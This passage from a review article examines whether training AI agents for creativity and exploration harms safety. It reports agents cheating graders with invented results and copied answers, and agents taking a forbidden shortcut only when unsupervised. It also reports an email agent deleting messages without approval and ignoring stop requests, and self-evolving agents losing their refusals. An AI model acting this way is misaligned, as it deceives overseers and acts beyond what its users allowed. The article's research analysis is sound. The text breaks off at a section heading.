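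In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on harmless text and got a different result for ordinary examples. A judge model scored answers to harmful requests from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, explicit harmful help. After training on ordinary examples, the models' average scores on three benchmarks were between 1.0 and 1.7. After training on harmless examples that the models had tended to refuse, the averages were between 1.9 and 2.8. Training the models to answer harmless requests they used to refuse had made them less likely to refuse harmful ones.

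The two experiments may disagree about ordinary text because Fraser and colleagues used nearly 15 times as many examples, different models and a different measure of harm. The result of Wang, Hu and colleagues still suggests a risk for programmes that produce fiction. If a model refuses to write a convincing poisoner or swindler, a developer might train it on harmless crime stories to make it less cautious. This would teach it to answer requests it used to refuse. The size of the risk is unknown because the experiment did not use stories, but a filter that checks training data only for harmful content would not detect the risk.

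Reinforcement learning can make a model refuse less often even when the reward has nothing to do with novelty. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two models that received the same GRPO training on a number puzzle. The first model's refusal rate fell by 18.2 points and the second's by 10.5. The models differed in the text they saw late in pretraining, which was general web text for the first and safety-related text for the second. A drop in refusals after creativity training would therefore not necessarily be the result of the novelty reward.

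Unusual content may affect safety even when it is harmless. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in research on AI misalignment, describes fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 exchanges that expressed unpopular tastes in art, music, colours and architecture. The exchanges were harmless, but the training produced emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training. Unpopular taste is very different from creativity, however. A model that always prefers ugly buildings departs from ordinary opinion, but its answers may be no more diverse than before.

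No published experiment seems to have measured refusal rates before and after training for creativity. The closest evidence comes from Ismayilzada and colleagues, who informally report more unsafe answers and describe the relationship between creativity and other values as underexplored. To test this properly, researchers would train some copies of a model for quality alone and others for quality and novelty, using the same prompts, and then compare their refusal rates. They would need several training runs of each kind, since Fraser and colleagues saw a nine-point difference between runs that differed only in their random seed.

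Such a test should also look at the content of the answers, because fulfilling a request is not always harmful. Fraser and colleagues used a Google moderation tool to score the toxicity of answers to requests for hate speech. After fine-tuning on Dolly, the Mistral model's answers became more toxic on average, and some were extremely toxic. The Llama model fulfilled more requests than before, but the average toxicity of its answers changed less, and one answer counted as a failure was essentially harmless.

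### Creativity and factual error

A novel answer to a factual question is usually wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), an overview of what language models can't do, describes a trade-off between accuracy and variety, controlled by temperature. Text is repetitive but mostly accurate at temperatures between about 0.1 and 0.5, and more varied but often contains invented details between 1 and 2. The trade-off matters less in fiction, where many continuations are equally acceptable.

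Prompting for variety doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues asked nine models 300 factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. With a direct request, the first answer was correct 31.0% of the time. With verbalized sampling, the answer the model rated most probable was correct 32.9% of the time, and adding step-by-step reasoning raised this to 34.8%. Step-by-step reasoning alone scored 34.2%, so most of that last gain probably came from the reasoning.

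However, this measure ignores the other answers, which matter when the goal is creativity. Verbalized sampling produced at least one correct answer among five for 44.8% of the questions. If each question has one correct answer and the five answers all differ, at least four are false, so a program that picked one at random would be right at most 9% of the time. Verbalized sampling is therefore safe for factual questions only if the program uses the model's top answer or checks the others.

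*Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) attributes the trade-off to the model's internal workings. Its experiments on two models switched off individual components, pushed internal activity in directions associated with creativity, and compared how the models represent creativity and factuality. All three suggested that creativity and hallucination (producing false statements) rely on overlapping computations. The paper concludes that the trade-off is part of how current models work and that better prompting or sampling can't remove it. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result, because a model that lists several possible answers can still rank the best one first, which lets the operator choose between variety and accuracy for each task.

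Reducing hallucination can make a model less safe. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3-8B to make its answers more truthful. The strongest adjustment raised accuracy on a test of common misconceptions from 14.4% to 26.1%, but it also raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark from 0.8% to 74.8%. A gentler adjustment raised accuracy to 15.6% and the share of successful harmful requests to 2.2%. Two existing methods for improving truthfulness also made the model easier to misuse.

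Mahmoud and colleagues found that some parts of the model contribute to both false answers and refusals, so suppressing one can suppress the other. They identified the internal features involved in refusal and stopped fine-tuning from changing them, which preserved refusals in their tests.

Harmful compliance and factual error can move in opposite directions. An operator who adds a reward for accuracy to a creativity programme should therefore measure refusals again afterwards, even if the model now invents fewer facts. However, the fact that creativity training increases hallucination does not mean it must also strengthen refusals. The experiments changed different things in different models, and nobody has shown that the effects combine in this way.

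## Testing whether exploring agents cause more harm

Each command an agent issues has to be checked before it runs, because it may be impossible to undo a deletion or a payment. Text can be filtered after the model has finished writing, so an operator can sample 64 stories and throw away 63 of them.

One disaster can also outweigh many successes. Suppose an agent tries 100 new ways of speeding up a company's software. Ninety-nine save ten hours of work each, and one destroys records that take 2,000 hours to rebuild. The company ends up 1,010 hours worse off.

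Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without making mistakes of this kind. Researchers often study it in small simulated worlds, where mistakes do no real harm. In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues published a well-known set of these worlds, the AI Safety Gridworlds. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned nine of the gridworlds into text so that language models could play them.

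### Two scores for the same behaviour

In each gridworld, the agent moves one square at a time around a grid of characters, for up to 50 steps. The prompt gives the agent's own symbol and the four possible moves, but not the goal or the rules. The observed reward is the score that the agent receives and that training tries to raise. The hidden reward measures what the designer actually wanted, and the agent never receives it. Çağatan and Zhao used four of the worlds for training:

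- In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a circuit. It earns observed reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can score by stepping on and off a single tile. The hidden reward depends on progress around the circuit.
- In Absent Supervisor, the shortest route to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. Crossing it lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present, but lowers the hidden reward either way.
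- In Island Navigation, which tests safe exploration, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. The two rewards are the same.
- In Distributional Shift, obstacles move between training and testing. Again, the two rewards are the same.

They trained four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters (B), using GRPO with four attempts per group. Models of every size did well in Distributional Shift. The table gives approximate final scores for the larger models in the two worlds where the rewards differ.

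| World | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | 7B and 14B | 22 | 0 |
| Absent Supervisor | 7B, two of three runs | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14B | 40 | 25 |

In Boat Race, agents of every size learned to step back and forth on one arrow, although completing laps would have earned a hidden reward of about 50. In Absent Supervisor, the 1.5B and 3B models ended with hidden rewards near zero. Çağatan and Zhao stopped the 14B runs in the table before the scores had settled because the runs were too expensive.

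Training created a gap between the two rewards but did not lower the hidden one. Before training, the 14B model scored −62.5 on both rewards in Absent Supervisor, and its hidden reward in Boat Race was −28.7. The hidden reward in Absent Supervisor also depends on reaching the goal, so it can rise while the agent keeps crossing the forbidden tile.

### When too little exploration causes harm

Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure to explore. A language model can read the grid well enough to head straight for the nearest reward, so it seldom tries another route. GRPO can reinforce only what the model tries. If an agent takes the safe route in 1% of its attempts, only about 4% of groups of four attempts will include it.

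Their explanation fits Island Navigation best. The smaller models headed for the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal, since reaching either one ends the game. The agent loses a point for every step, so entering the water after a few steps lost fewer points than wandering for 50. GRPO therefore made the fatal move more likely. The 7B model also headed for the water. One run of the 14B model found the goal and scored about 45, close to the maximum, but the other runs did not do so reliably. An agent that had tried more routes early in training could have become safer and more successful.

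In the other two worlds, finding the safe route might not have been enough. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps in Boat Race without any training on the task, but its observed reward was 24, hardly more than the 22 that the trained agents got from a single arrow. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut saves steps and carries no penalty when the supervisor is away, so it earns more observed reward than the safe route. The 14B model's observed reward of 40 is about the maximum, which it could hardly have reached while incurring the supervisor's penalty. It had probably learned the safe route and used it only under supervision. More exploration would not have corrected that, because the shortcut scored higher.

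Çağatan and Zhao's attempts to encourage exploration support the same conclusion. Their prompt told the agent to consider unvisited areas and to question whether the obvious move was best. In Absent Supervisor, the agent explored more at first, but once it found the shortcut, it settled on the same unsafe route as before. Letting the agent see its last ten steps instead of two didn't help, and neither did a training method that judged individual steps as well as whole attempts.

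They also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability over more tokens. A weight of 0.01 made almost no difference, and a weight of 0.1 made the model's output incoherent. An entropy bonus makes each token less predictable, but taking a different route requires a series of consistent moves. A high sampling temperature has the same weakness, since it can garble a story without giving it a new plot.

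Unlike the robots in Lehman and Stanley's maze, none of these agents received a reward for reaching new places. Such a reward might have led them to the goal in Island Navigation, but it would also have rewarded them for entering each new stretch of water. That is acceptable in a simulation, where agents can learn where the water is by entering it, but a real robot might not survive the first time.

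A model can also get a good safety score by accident, as one of the untrained models did. One of the other gridworlds has a tile that sometimes shuts the agent down, and the hidden reward is higher if the agent does not avoid it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41, about the maximum, because it mistook the tile for an object to collect and walked into it. An operator who saw only the score might conclude that the model accepted being shut down.

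### Related models with and without heavy reinforcement learning

Agents that work with files and software can take many more shortcuts than agents in a gridworld. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each job had an honest solution but also left openings for cheating. In one, the agent had to train a small model and report its accuracy, but the program that checked submissions never opened the model file. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read that program, then submitted an empty model file along with invented results.

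R1-Zero cheated in 13.9% of cases (95% confidence interval 10.0% to 18.5%). DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining, cheated in 0.6% (0.1% to 2.6%). V3's post-training relied mainly on imitating examples, while R1-Zero went straight from base model to reinforcement learning. The exact rates may be unreliable, because each family of tasks had ten instances with six steps each, so a single case of cheating should amount to 1.7%, yet Thaman lists rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for V3 in each family. The difference between the models is large enough that it would remain even if the rates were heavily rounded.

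The two models differ in their whole post-training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of exploration, or even of reinforcement learning. Thaman calls the comparison observational for this reason. R1-Zero may cheat more because of what it learned from its rewards, or because it never received the examples that V3 was trained on to behave like an assistant. Neither model received a novelty reward, and the benchmark does not measure how many approaches a model tries. Isolating exploration would require paired training runs with and without a novelty reward, as in a proper test of refusals, but counting harmful actions.

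Some of the recorded cheating began with ordinary exploration. OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a large log. It listed the contents of the task folder, found a file of precomputed answers that the instructions had not mentioned, and copied them. Exploration led o3 to the answers, but the harm came from copying them. An honest agent might well have listed the same folder and left the file alone.

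Every model also cheated more often when the tasks were harder. Thaman made versions of the tasks that had the same opportunities to cheat but needed more honest work, a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Claude Opus 4.5's cheating rate rose from 0% to 1.2%, which on its own could be chance, and R1-Zero's rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. Creativity programmes often give agents problems that have no known solution, so these agents may cheat more because the honest work is hard, even if the novelty reward has no effect of its own.

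The openings for cheating were fairly easy to close. Stricter checks and blocking access to the grading files cut the average rate of cheating from 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents still completed 82.8% of tasks, compared with 83.2% before.

### Agents that learn from their own past

Some agents keep changing after release by saving notes about earlier tasks, writing tools for later use or training on their own output. The Darwin Gödel Machine similarly keeps its modified agents. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls it misevolution when these changes make an agent behave badly without anyone attacking it.

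In one experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B solved ordinary programming problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it drew from them. When then asked for harmful code, it refused 99.4% of requests without the saved strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that produced working harmful results rose less than refusals fell, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because many attempts failed. Telling the agent to treat the saved strategies as references rather than rules brought refusals back up to 66.9%.

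*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of seven models. The agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household, then received harmful ones. The share of harmful tasks they carried out rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. On one web benchmark, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

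The saved experience contained only examples of completing tasks, not of declining them. To check whether longer prompts explained the increase in harm, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful web tasks with the experience and 38% with the extra instructions. Some of the increase reflects greater skill. In the household tests, 39% of the cases in which Claude became unsafe happened because the saved examples corrected formatting errors that had blocked its actions. Adding memories of refusing harmful tasks made the agents safer, but they also refused more harmless ones.

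A single event can change an agent's behaviour. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent after every ten. It remained safe for most of the first 60 rounds. After it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, it began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and its safety score collapsed. The safety of models that trained on their own tasks declined gradually. An operator who tests such a system once a month could easily miss a sudden change like the refund agent's.

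Novelty-seeking probably didn't cause any of this, because the agents were repeating what had worked before in situations where it no longer fitted. That is closer to too little exploration than too much. Open-ended searches carry the same risk because they also keep and reuse whatever scored well, not because they reward novelty.

In one of Shao and colleagues' experiments, an automatic search for a better way to organise a coding agent settled on writing three solutions and having a model combine or choose among them. This is closer to the methods that creativity programmes use, since generating several candidates is a standard way to get variety. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the choosing step favoured the most detailed solution, which may also be the most dangerous when the request is for malware. Operators who generate several candidates therefore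 need a selection step that can reject all of them.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared self-changing agents with copies that could not change. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health records and finances. The researchers searched for safety tests that the fixed agents passed and the changing ones failed. Across all the candidate tests that the search produced, the changing agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the fixed ones 833 (24%). This gap may be too wide, since the researchers kept revising tests to produce that difference. In the headline result, the changing agents failed 43.9% of 720 tests and the fixed ones failed none, but the zero is a result of how those tests were selected.

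The failures that Das and colleagues describe again come from reusing a solution too broadly. One agent wrote itself a tool that made hiding private details optional instead of the default. This may have been convenient for the task at hand, but every later task that used the tool could expose those details. The changing agents also completed more of the selected test tasks (47.2% compared with 35.7%), so an operator who measured only success would see an improvement.

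### The OpenClaw inbox

OpenClaw is a personal agent that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as email. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked it to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing without approval. It began deleting emails anyway. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes a screenshot in which she tells the agent three times within about two minutes to stop. The agent continues, and one of its comments reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old". The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue reportedly had to end the process on the Mac mini running it.

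Yue explained that the request had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent's software shortens the earlier part of a long session so that the session fits into the model's input. Compaction removed the instruction to wait for approval.

Some people suspected that other instructions had told the agent to take the initiative. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's reply that she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, though she might have missed one. Lost instructions are still the most likely cause of the first deletions, but they don't explain why the agent ignored the later messages, which had only just arrived. Persistence, or software that did not pass new messages to the model in time, would explain that better. Novelty-seeking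 is a poor explanation for either the deletions or the ignored messages, because deleting old emails batch after batch is very repetitive.

### Persistence in OpenAI's agents

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to work on hard problems for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not covered, and OpenAI paused access until it had improved the training and monitoring. The company says that persistence gives such models more opportunities for unwanted actions, just as drawing more answers gives rare failures more chances to occur. In a passage quoted by the LessWrong user generichousewife b, OpenAI also reports that its models remembered instructions less well in long sessions. Training a model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. Persistence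 and forgetting therefore both seem to have contributed to the failures, as they probably did in the case of Yue's inbox.

OpenAI has also published a list of incidents in which its models disobeyed instructions or took unauthorised actions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June. OpenAI discovered many of them only months later. The list can't show how often such incidents happen, because it leaves out tasks that went normally.

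Persistence is a more likely cause of these incidents than novelty-seeking. OpenAI described one of the models involved as "highly persistent". Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who points to training as the cause of an earlier incident. When a scoring program misses a cheat, it rewards the model for cheating, which makes similar cheats more likely. The two explanations are compatible, because a model rewarded only for finishing a task will learn to keep going when something blocks it.

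An agent that keeps going after the usual method fails must try something else, which can look like creativity. This exploration comes from the pressure to finish, so removing a novelty reward would do little to stop it.

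## Arguments that unlimited exploration cannot be made safe

Experiments on agents last a limited time, so they can't show what would happen if an agent explored forever. Some researchers have tried to work this out by argument instead. One argument starts from a definition of a system that never runs out of new things, and another starts from a theorem about an agent that never stops trying new things.

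### What makes a system open-ended

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define an open-ended system by how well an observer can predict it. The system produces a series of outputs, which might be songs, proofs or successive versions of an agent. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting output number T after studying the first t outputs, and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

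- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Later outputs keep getting harder to predict for an observer who stops learning, but predictions of any given future output would improve if the observer kept learning.

Suppose an observer who has studied t outputs predicts the Tth output with an error of 1 − t/T. After 10 outputs, the error is 0.5 for the 20th output, 0.9 for the 100th and 0.99 for the 1,000th. After 50 outputs, the error for the 100th falls to 0.5. The definition excludes both kinds of noisy television, because pure static stops being novel once the viewer has learned its statistics, and a set that jumps between unrelated channels is never learnable.

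Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft may be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which can't learn from the designs, or for a superintelligent alien, which finds nothing new in them. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended for people because during training it kept finding strategies that beat even players who had studied its earlier ones. AdA, an agent trained on a huge range of simulated tasks, qualifies only for about a month of training, after which its novelty levels off. A language model trained once on a fixed dataset isn't open-ended for an observer who can model that dataset, although retraining it on new data or building a search around it could make it so.

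### From unpredictable outputs to unpredictable harm

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) build on this definition in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. They argue that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable, that safety checks on them can therefore become outdated, and that developers face an unavoidable trade-off among speed, novelty and safety.

The unpredictability follows from the definition only for an observer who has stopped learning. In the example above, someone who has studied 99 outputs has an error of 0.01 for the hundredth, and the error for the next output keeps shrinking as they study more. If the formula were T² − t² instead, that error would keep growing. Both formulas meet the definition, so the definition doesn't settle whether an overseer who keeps learning would fall behind.

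Sheth and colleagues also make a small mathematical mistake. They infer from a higher average error on later outputs that the observer gives those outputs a lower average probability. With the usual logarithmic error, this does not always follow. An observer who gives every actual output a probability of 0.5 has an average error of 0.69. One who gives half of them 0.99 and the other half 0.02 has a higher average error, 1.96, but also a slightly higher average probability, 0.505. The argument still holds if it is stated in terms of error alone.

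A more serious gap is that unpredictable content doesn't imply unpredictable harm. Imagine a program that composes melodies forever, each developing ideas from earlier ones. Someone who stops listening will find later melodies harder and harder to predict, while someone who keeps listening will learn to follow the style. The program meets the definition, yet even a listener who can't predict the next output can be sure it will be a harmless melody. Similarly, AlphaGo can surprise its opponents only by where it places a stone.

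The argument therefore also needs the premise that the system can produce harmful outputs and that its search has a real chance of finding them. This is true of Sheth and colleagues' example, a system that makes scientific discoveries and might find something that helps people create dangerous biological agents. It is also true of an agent that can delete files or make payments. But in those cases much of the danger comes from what the system can do, and a repetitive agent with the same access could be dangerous too.

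### Safety checks that expire

Sheth and colleagues express the risk of a future output A as

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t],

where h is the harm the output does and M_t is what the observer has learned by time t. An output is acceptable if its risk is no higher than a limit ε. Safety certification fails if, for some t < t′ < t*,

R_t(output t′) ≤ ε and R_t(output t*) > ε.

The formula describes an expired check but doesn't show that every check must expire, and the melody program's never does. It also misses the most worrying case, because both estimates use what the observer knows at the same moment. Suppose the limit is 1%, and before release an operator estimates a risk of 0.5% for the tenth output and 2% for the thousandth. That operator already knows to stop before the thousandth. The formula doesn't cover the dangerous mistake, which would be to estimate 0.5% for the thousandth output when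 the true risk is 2%.

Sheth and colleagues apply the same argument structure to misalignment, where a system's behaviour departs from human values. They acknowledge that this failure is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone", because the definition of open-endedness does not refer to human values.

Safety checks can still stop being valid in practice, as they did for the customer-service agent that learned to hand out refunds. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a better explanation than novelty. Input filters, safety training and the walls of a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software) all rely on the system staying the same until the next audit, but a system that rewrites its own parts keeps changing. Small changes can also add up unnoticed. If an alarm goes off only when the refusal rate drops by more than two points in one generation, a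 system whose rate drops by one point per generation can lose 20 points in 20 generations without triggering it.

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) makes a related argument about systems that train only on data they have generated themselves. Such a system receives no outside correction after the start, so nothing pulls it back towards the original standard of safety. Because the conclusion depends on this isolation, it would also apply to a system that retrained on its own dull, repetitive output, but not to a highly inventive one that received regular outside feedback.

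Nobody yet knows how to guarantee safety through a long series of such changes, though that doesn't prove it is impossible. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) finds that most existing methods give only partial evidence and control. One open problem it lists is how independent a judge has to be from the system it evaluates when both keep changing.

### Speed, novelty and safety

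Sheth and colleagues argue that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily makes the third worse, which they call the "impossible triangle". They describe this as a structural property of open-ended systems but do not derive it. Their main illustration is OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its registry of add-on skills. This shows that security lagged behind growth in one case, but it does not show that the lag was unavoidable. The melody program could become faster and more inventive without becoming less safe.

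A weaker version of the argument is plausible wherever people have to check the outputs. Suppose a reviewer works eight hours a day and needs 5 minutes to check a familiar kind of output and 30 minutes to check an unfamiliar one. The reviewer can check 96 familiar outputs or 16 unfamiliar ones a day. If the system produces outputs faster than this, or stranger ones that take longer to check, some go unchecked. But a second reviewer would double the limit, so it depends on how much is spent on review.

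Sheth and colleagues draw moderate conclusions. They accept that more exploration is tolerable in art and games than in robotics or drug discovery, and say their concern is unconstrained deployment where failures could be severe or irreversible. They also accept that open-ended search can improve safety, for example by generating varied attacks for testing other models, but say the same mechanisms can produce failures that are harder to predict. Their call for safety research before deployment does not depend on the triangle.

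### Creativity against control

Ecoffet and colleagues made a more tentative case in 2020. They describe two gaps, one between what a designer wants and what the search rewards, and another between what the search rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. For example, people evolved to feel hunger, which guides them to eat enough to survive, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. A designer who sets only what the search rewards has even less control over what the resulting agents will want.

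However, Ecoffet and colleagues also see benefits in this loss of control. People use birth control and devote themselves to art or justice instead of having as many children as possible, and much of what makes human life worthwhile seems to come from escaping evolution's incentives. If a designer could force agents to pursue the search's incentives exactly, the agents would be more predictable but could never improve on those incentives. Letting them depart from the incentives makes improvement possible, but nobody can be sure that the departure will be welcome.

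One metaphor describes two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and who learns the results. The free society may spread methods for making weapons, and the controlled one will probably discover much less.

The historical evidence on control is mixed. Breeders turned wolves into dogs and, in only 30 generations, produced tame foxes, so people can sometimes reshape what an open-ended process has made. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the intended problem. Ecoffet and colleagues say they have "few confident recommendations" and leave open whether the tension can be resolved.

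A useful experiment would be to run a search for a while, copy it, and let the copies continue with different random seeds. If the copies made very different discoveries but caused harm at similar rates, that would be direct evidence that the rate of harm can be predictable even when the discoveries are not.

Hughes and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, because outperforming people at a wide range of tasks requires knowledge that people don't have. A fixed collection of human data is unlikely to supply that knowledge, so the system will have to propose and test ideas, as scientists do. Hughes and colleagues think people can guide such a system, for instance by giving it feedback or designing it to explain its discoveries. But they say that directing an open-ended system towards a goal without losing its open-endedness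 is still an unsolved problem, and they want researchers to work on safety and open-endedness together.

They add that a system stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer understand its outputs, because it is no longer learnable. This follows from the definition but offers no protection, since the system could keep running after people stopped understanding it.

### An agent that tries everything

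Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a theorem about exploration itself. At each step, an agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Nothing ever resets. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate,

V*(history) − V^π(history) → 0 with probability 1.

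V^π is the agent's expected future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with distant rewards counting for less. V* is the most that any agent could expect from the same position. An agent at the bottom of a pit therefore counts as optimal if no agent could do better from there.

The theorem also assumes that the real environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption. It states that any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent no longer has recurring, recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. When the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer cause its own destruction.

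The proof works roughly like this:

1. Suppose the agent keeps passing an unmarked button but presses it only ten times.
2. Imagine another environment that is identical except that the eleventh press brings the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent has seen nothing that distinguishes the two environments, so it behaves the same way in both and never presses the button again.
4. In the imagined environment, it misses the best option forever, so it is not optimal in every environment after all.
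5. An agent that is optimal everywhere must therefore press the button infinitely often, and the same is true of every other plan it keeps having the chance to try.

If each attempt at a plan has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, the agent's chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 1%, that bound is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.7% after 500, and it approaches 0 as n grows. A second version of the theorem covers agents that become optimal only on average over time.

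The event can be anything that would show up in the agent's observations and rewards, so the theorem also applies to harm to others, such as erasing a hospital's records.

Cohen's forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* summarises the result as showing that this much exploration is enough to kill the agent. The theorem is weaker, because it also allows for incapacitation, which may be harmless. A chess program can't destroy itself, and Cohen and colleagues agree that nobody would call it incapacitated. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world is different, because it couldn't lose every means of destroying itself without losing many other abilities. But the theorem doesn't rule out a design that makes destruction, or some other disaster, impossible from the start.

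### Which agents the theorem covers

Cohen and colleagues discuss three agents that have the required guarantee. One uses Thompson sampling, repeatedly picking a possible environment at random, in proportion to how likely it considers each one, and acting for a while as if that environment were real. The other two, BayesExp and Inq, explore when they expect to learn enough from doing so. The result holds for all three even without the No Heaven Assumption. In their most general form, the agents are mathematical idealisations because they keep track of every computable environment, and researchers test approximations in small gridworlds.

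The argument does not cover AIXI, another idealised agent, because AIXI maximises expected reward given its beliefs and so can decide that more exploration isn't worthwhile. In a simplified example, one button always gives a reward of 0.5. A second button either never gives a reward or gives 1 from some unknown time onwards. At first, the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the second button will never give a reward and a 25% chance that it already does. Pressing it once is worth 0.5875 on average, more than the 0.5 from ignoring it. If the agent presses it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the button will never give a reward. Another press is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops trying.

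Real systems are further from the theorem's assumptions. No language model, GRPO-trained agent or quality-diversity search is guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment. Training often reduces exploration instead, as in the gridworlds where agents settled on one route and stopped looking for others. Many experiments also reset the environment after each attempt. Every real search ends at some point, and the theorem gives no time by which disaster must occur, so an operator can't use it to estimate the risk of a two-week search.

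A reader of the forum post objected that real agents have prior knowledge and needn't prepare for the laws of physics changing tomorrow. Cohen replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. That is a good reason to expect a trade-off between learning and safety, but it doesn't show that an agent must keep exploring until disaster strikes, because an agent can accept never knowing what some actions do.

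### Letting a mentor explore

In the post, Cohen advises, "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would have a person or another trusted party explore instead. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee on this principle. When Mentee expects to learn a lot from watching its mentor, it is more likely to hand over control for a while. The rest of the time, it does what seems best given its current beliefs. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing over control approaches 0 and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

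Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid with hidden traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents, and it handed over control in only 6.7% of steps. They warn that handing over control makes only the exploration safe, and that Mentee could still destroy itself by acting on a mistaken belief.

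Letting an agent ask a mentor for help does not always make exploration safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm and measure success as the product of the chances of avoiding one at each step. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent either has to ask its mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided it.

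Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that if the mentor's way of acting is regular enough to learn, and what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor over the whole period can approach 0 while it asks for help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning high rewards, without any resets. To show why a mentor is needed, the paper gives an example of two unknown actions, one of which leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent on its own can't tell which is which, but a mentor may know.

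So an agent can learn safely in a dangerous and unfamiliar world if these conditions hold, but they don't always. The inbox agent's instructions worked on a small test inbox and failed on a much larger one, although the two situations must have seemed similar. The guarantees also depend on how good the mentor is, which is a particular problem for a creativity programme. If an agent is looking for something nobody has tried, its mentor may not know whether it is safe either.

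## Setting limits and deciding whether to continue

When nobody can tell in advance whether an untried idea is safe, an operator can still limit what a mistake would affect and how long it takes someone to notice. Sheth and colleagues propose many safeguards for open-ended systems as directions for research, but report no tests of them.

### Limiting what a new idea can affect

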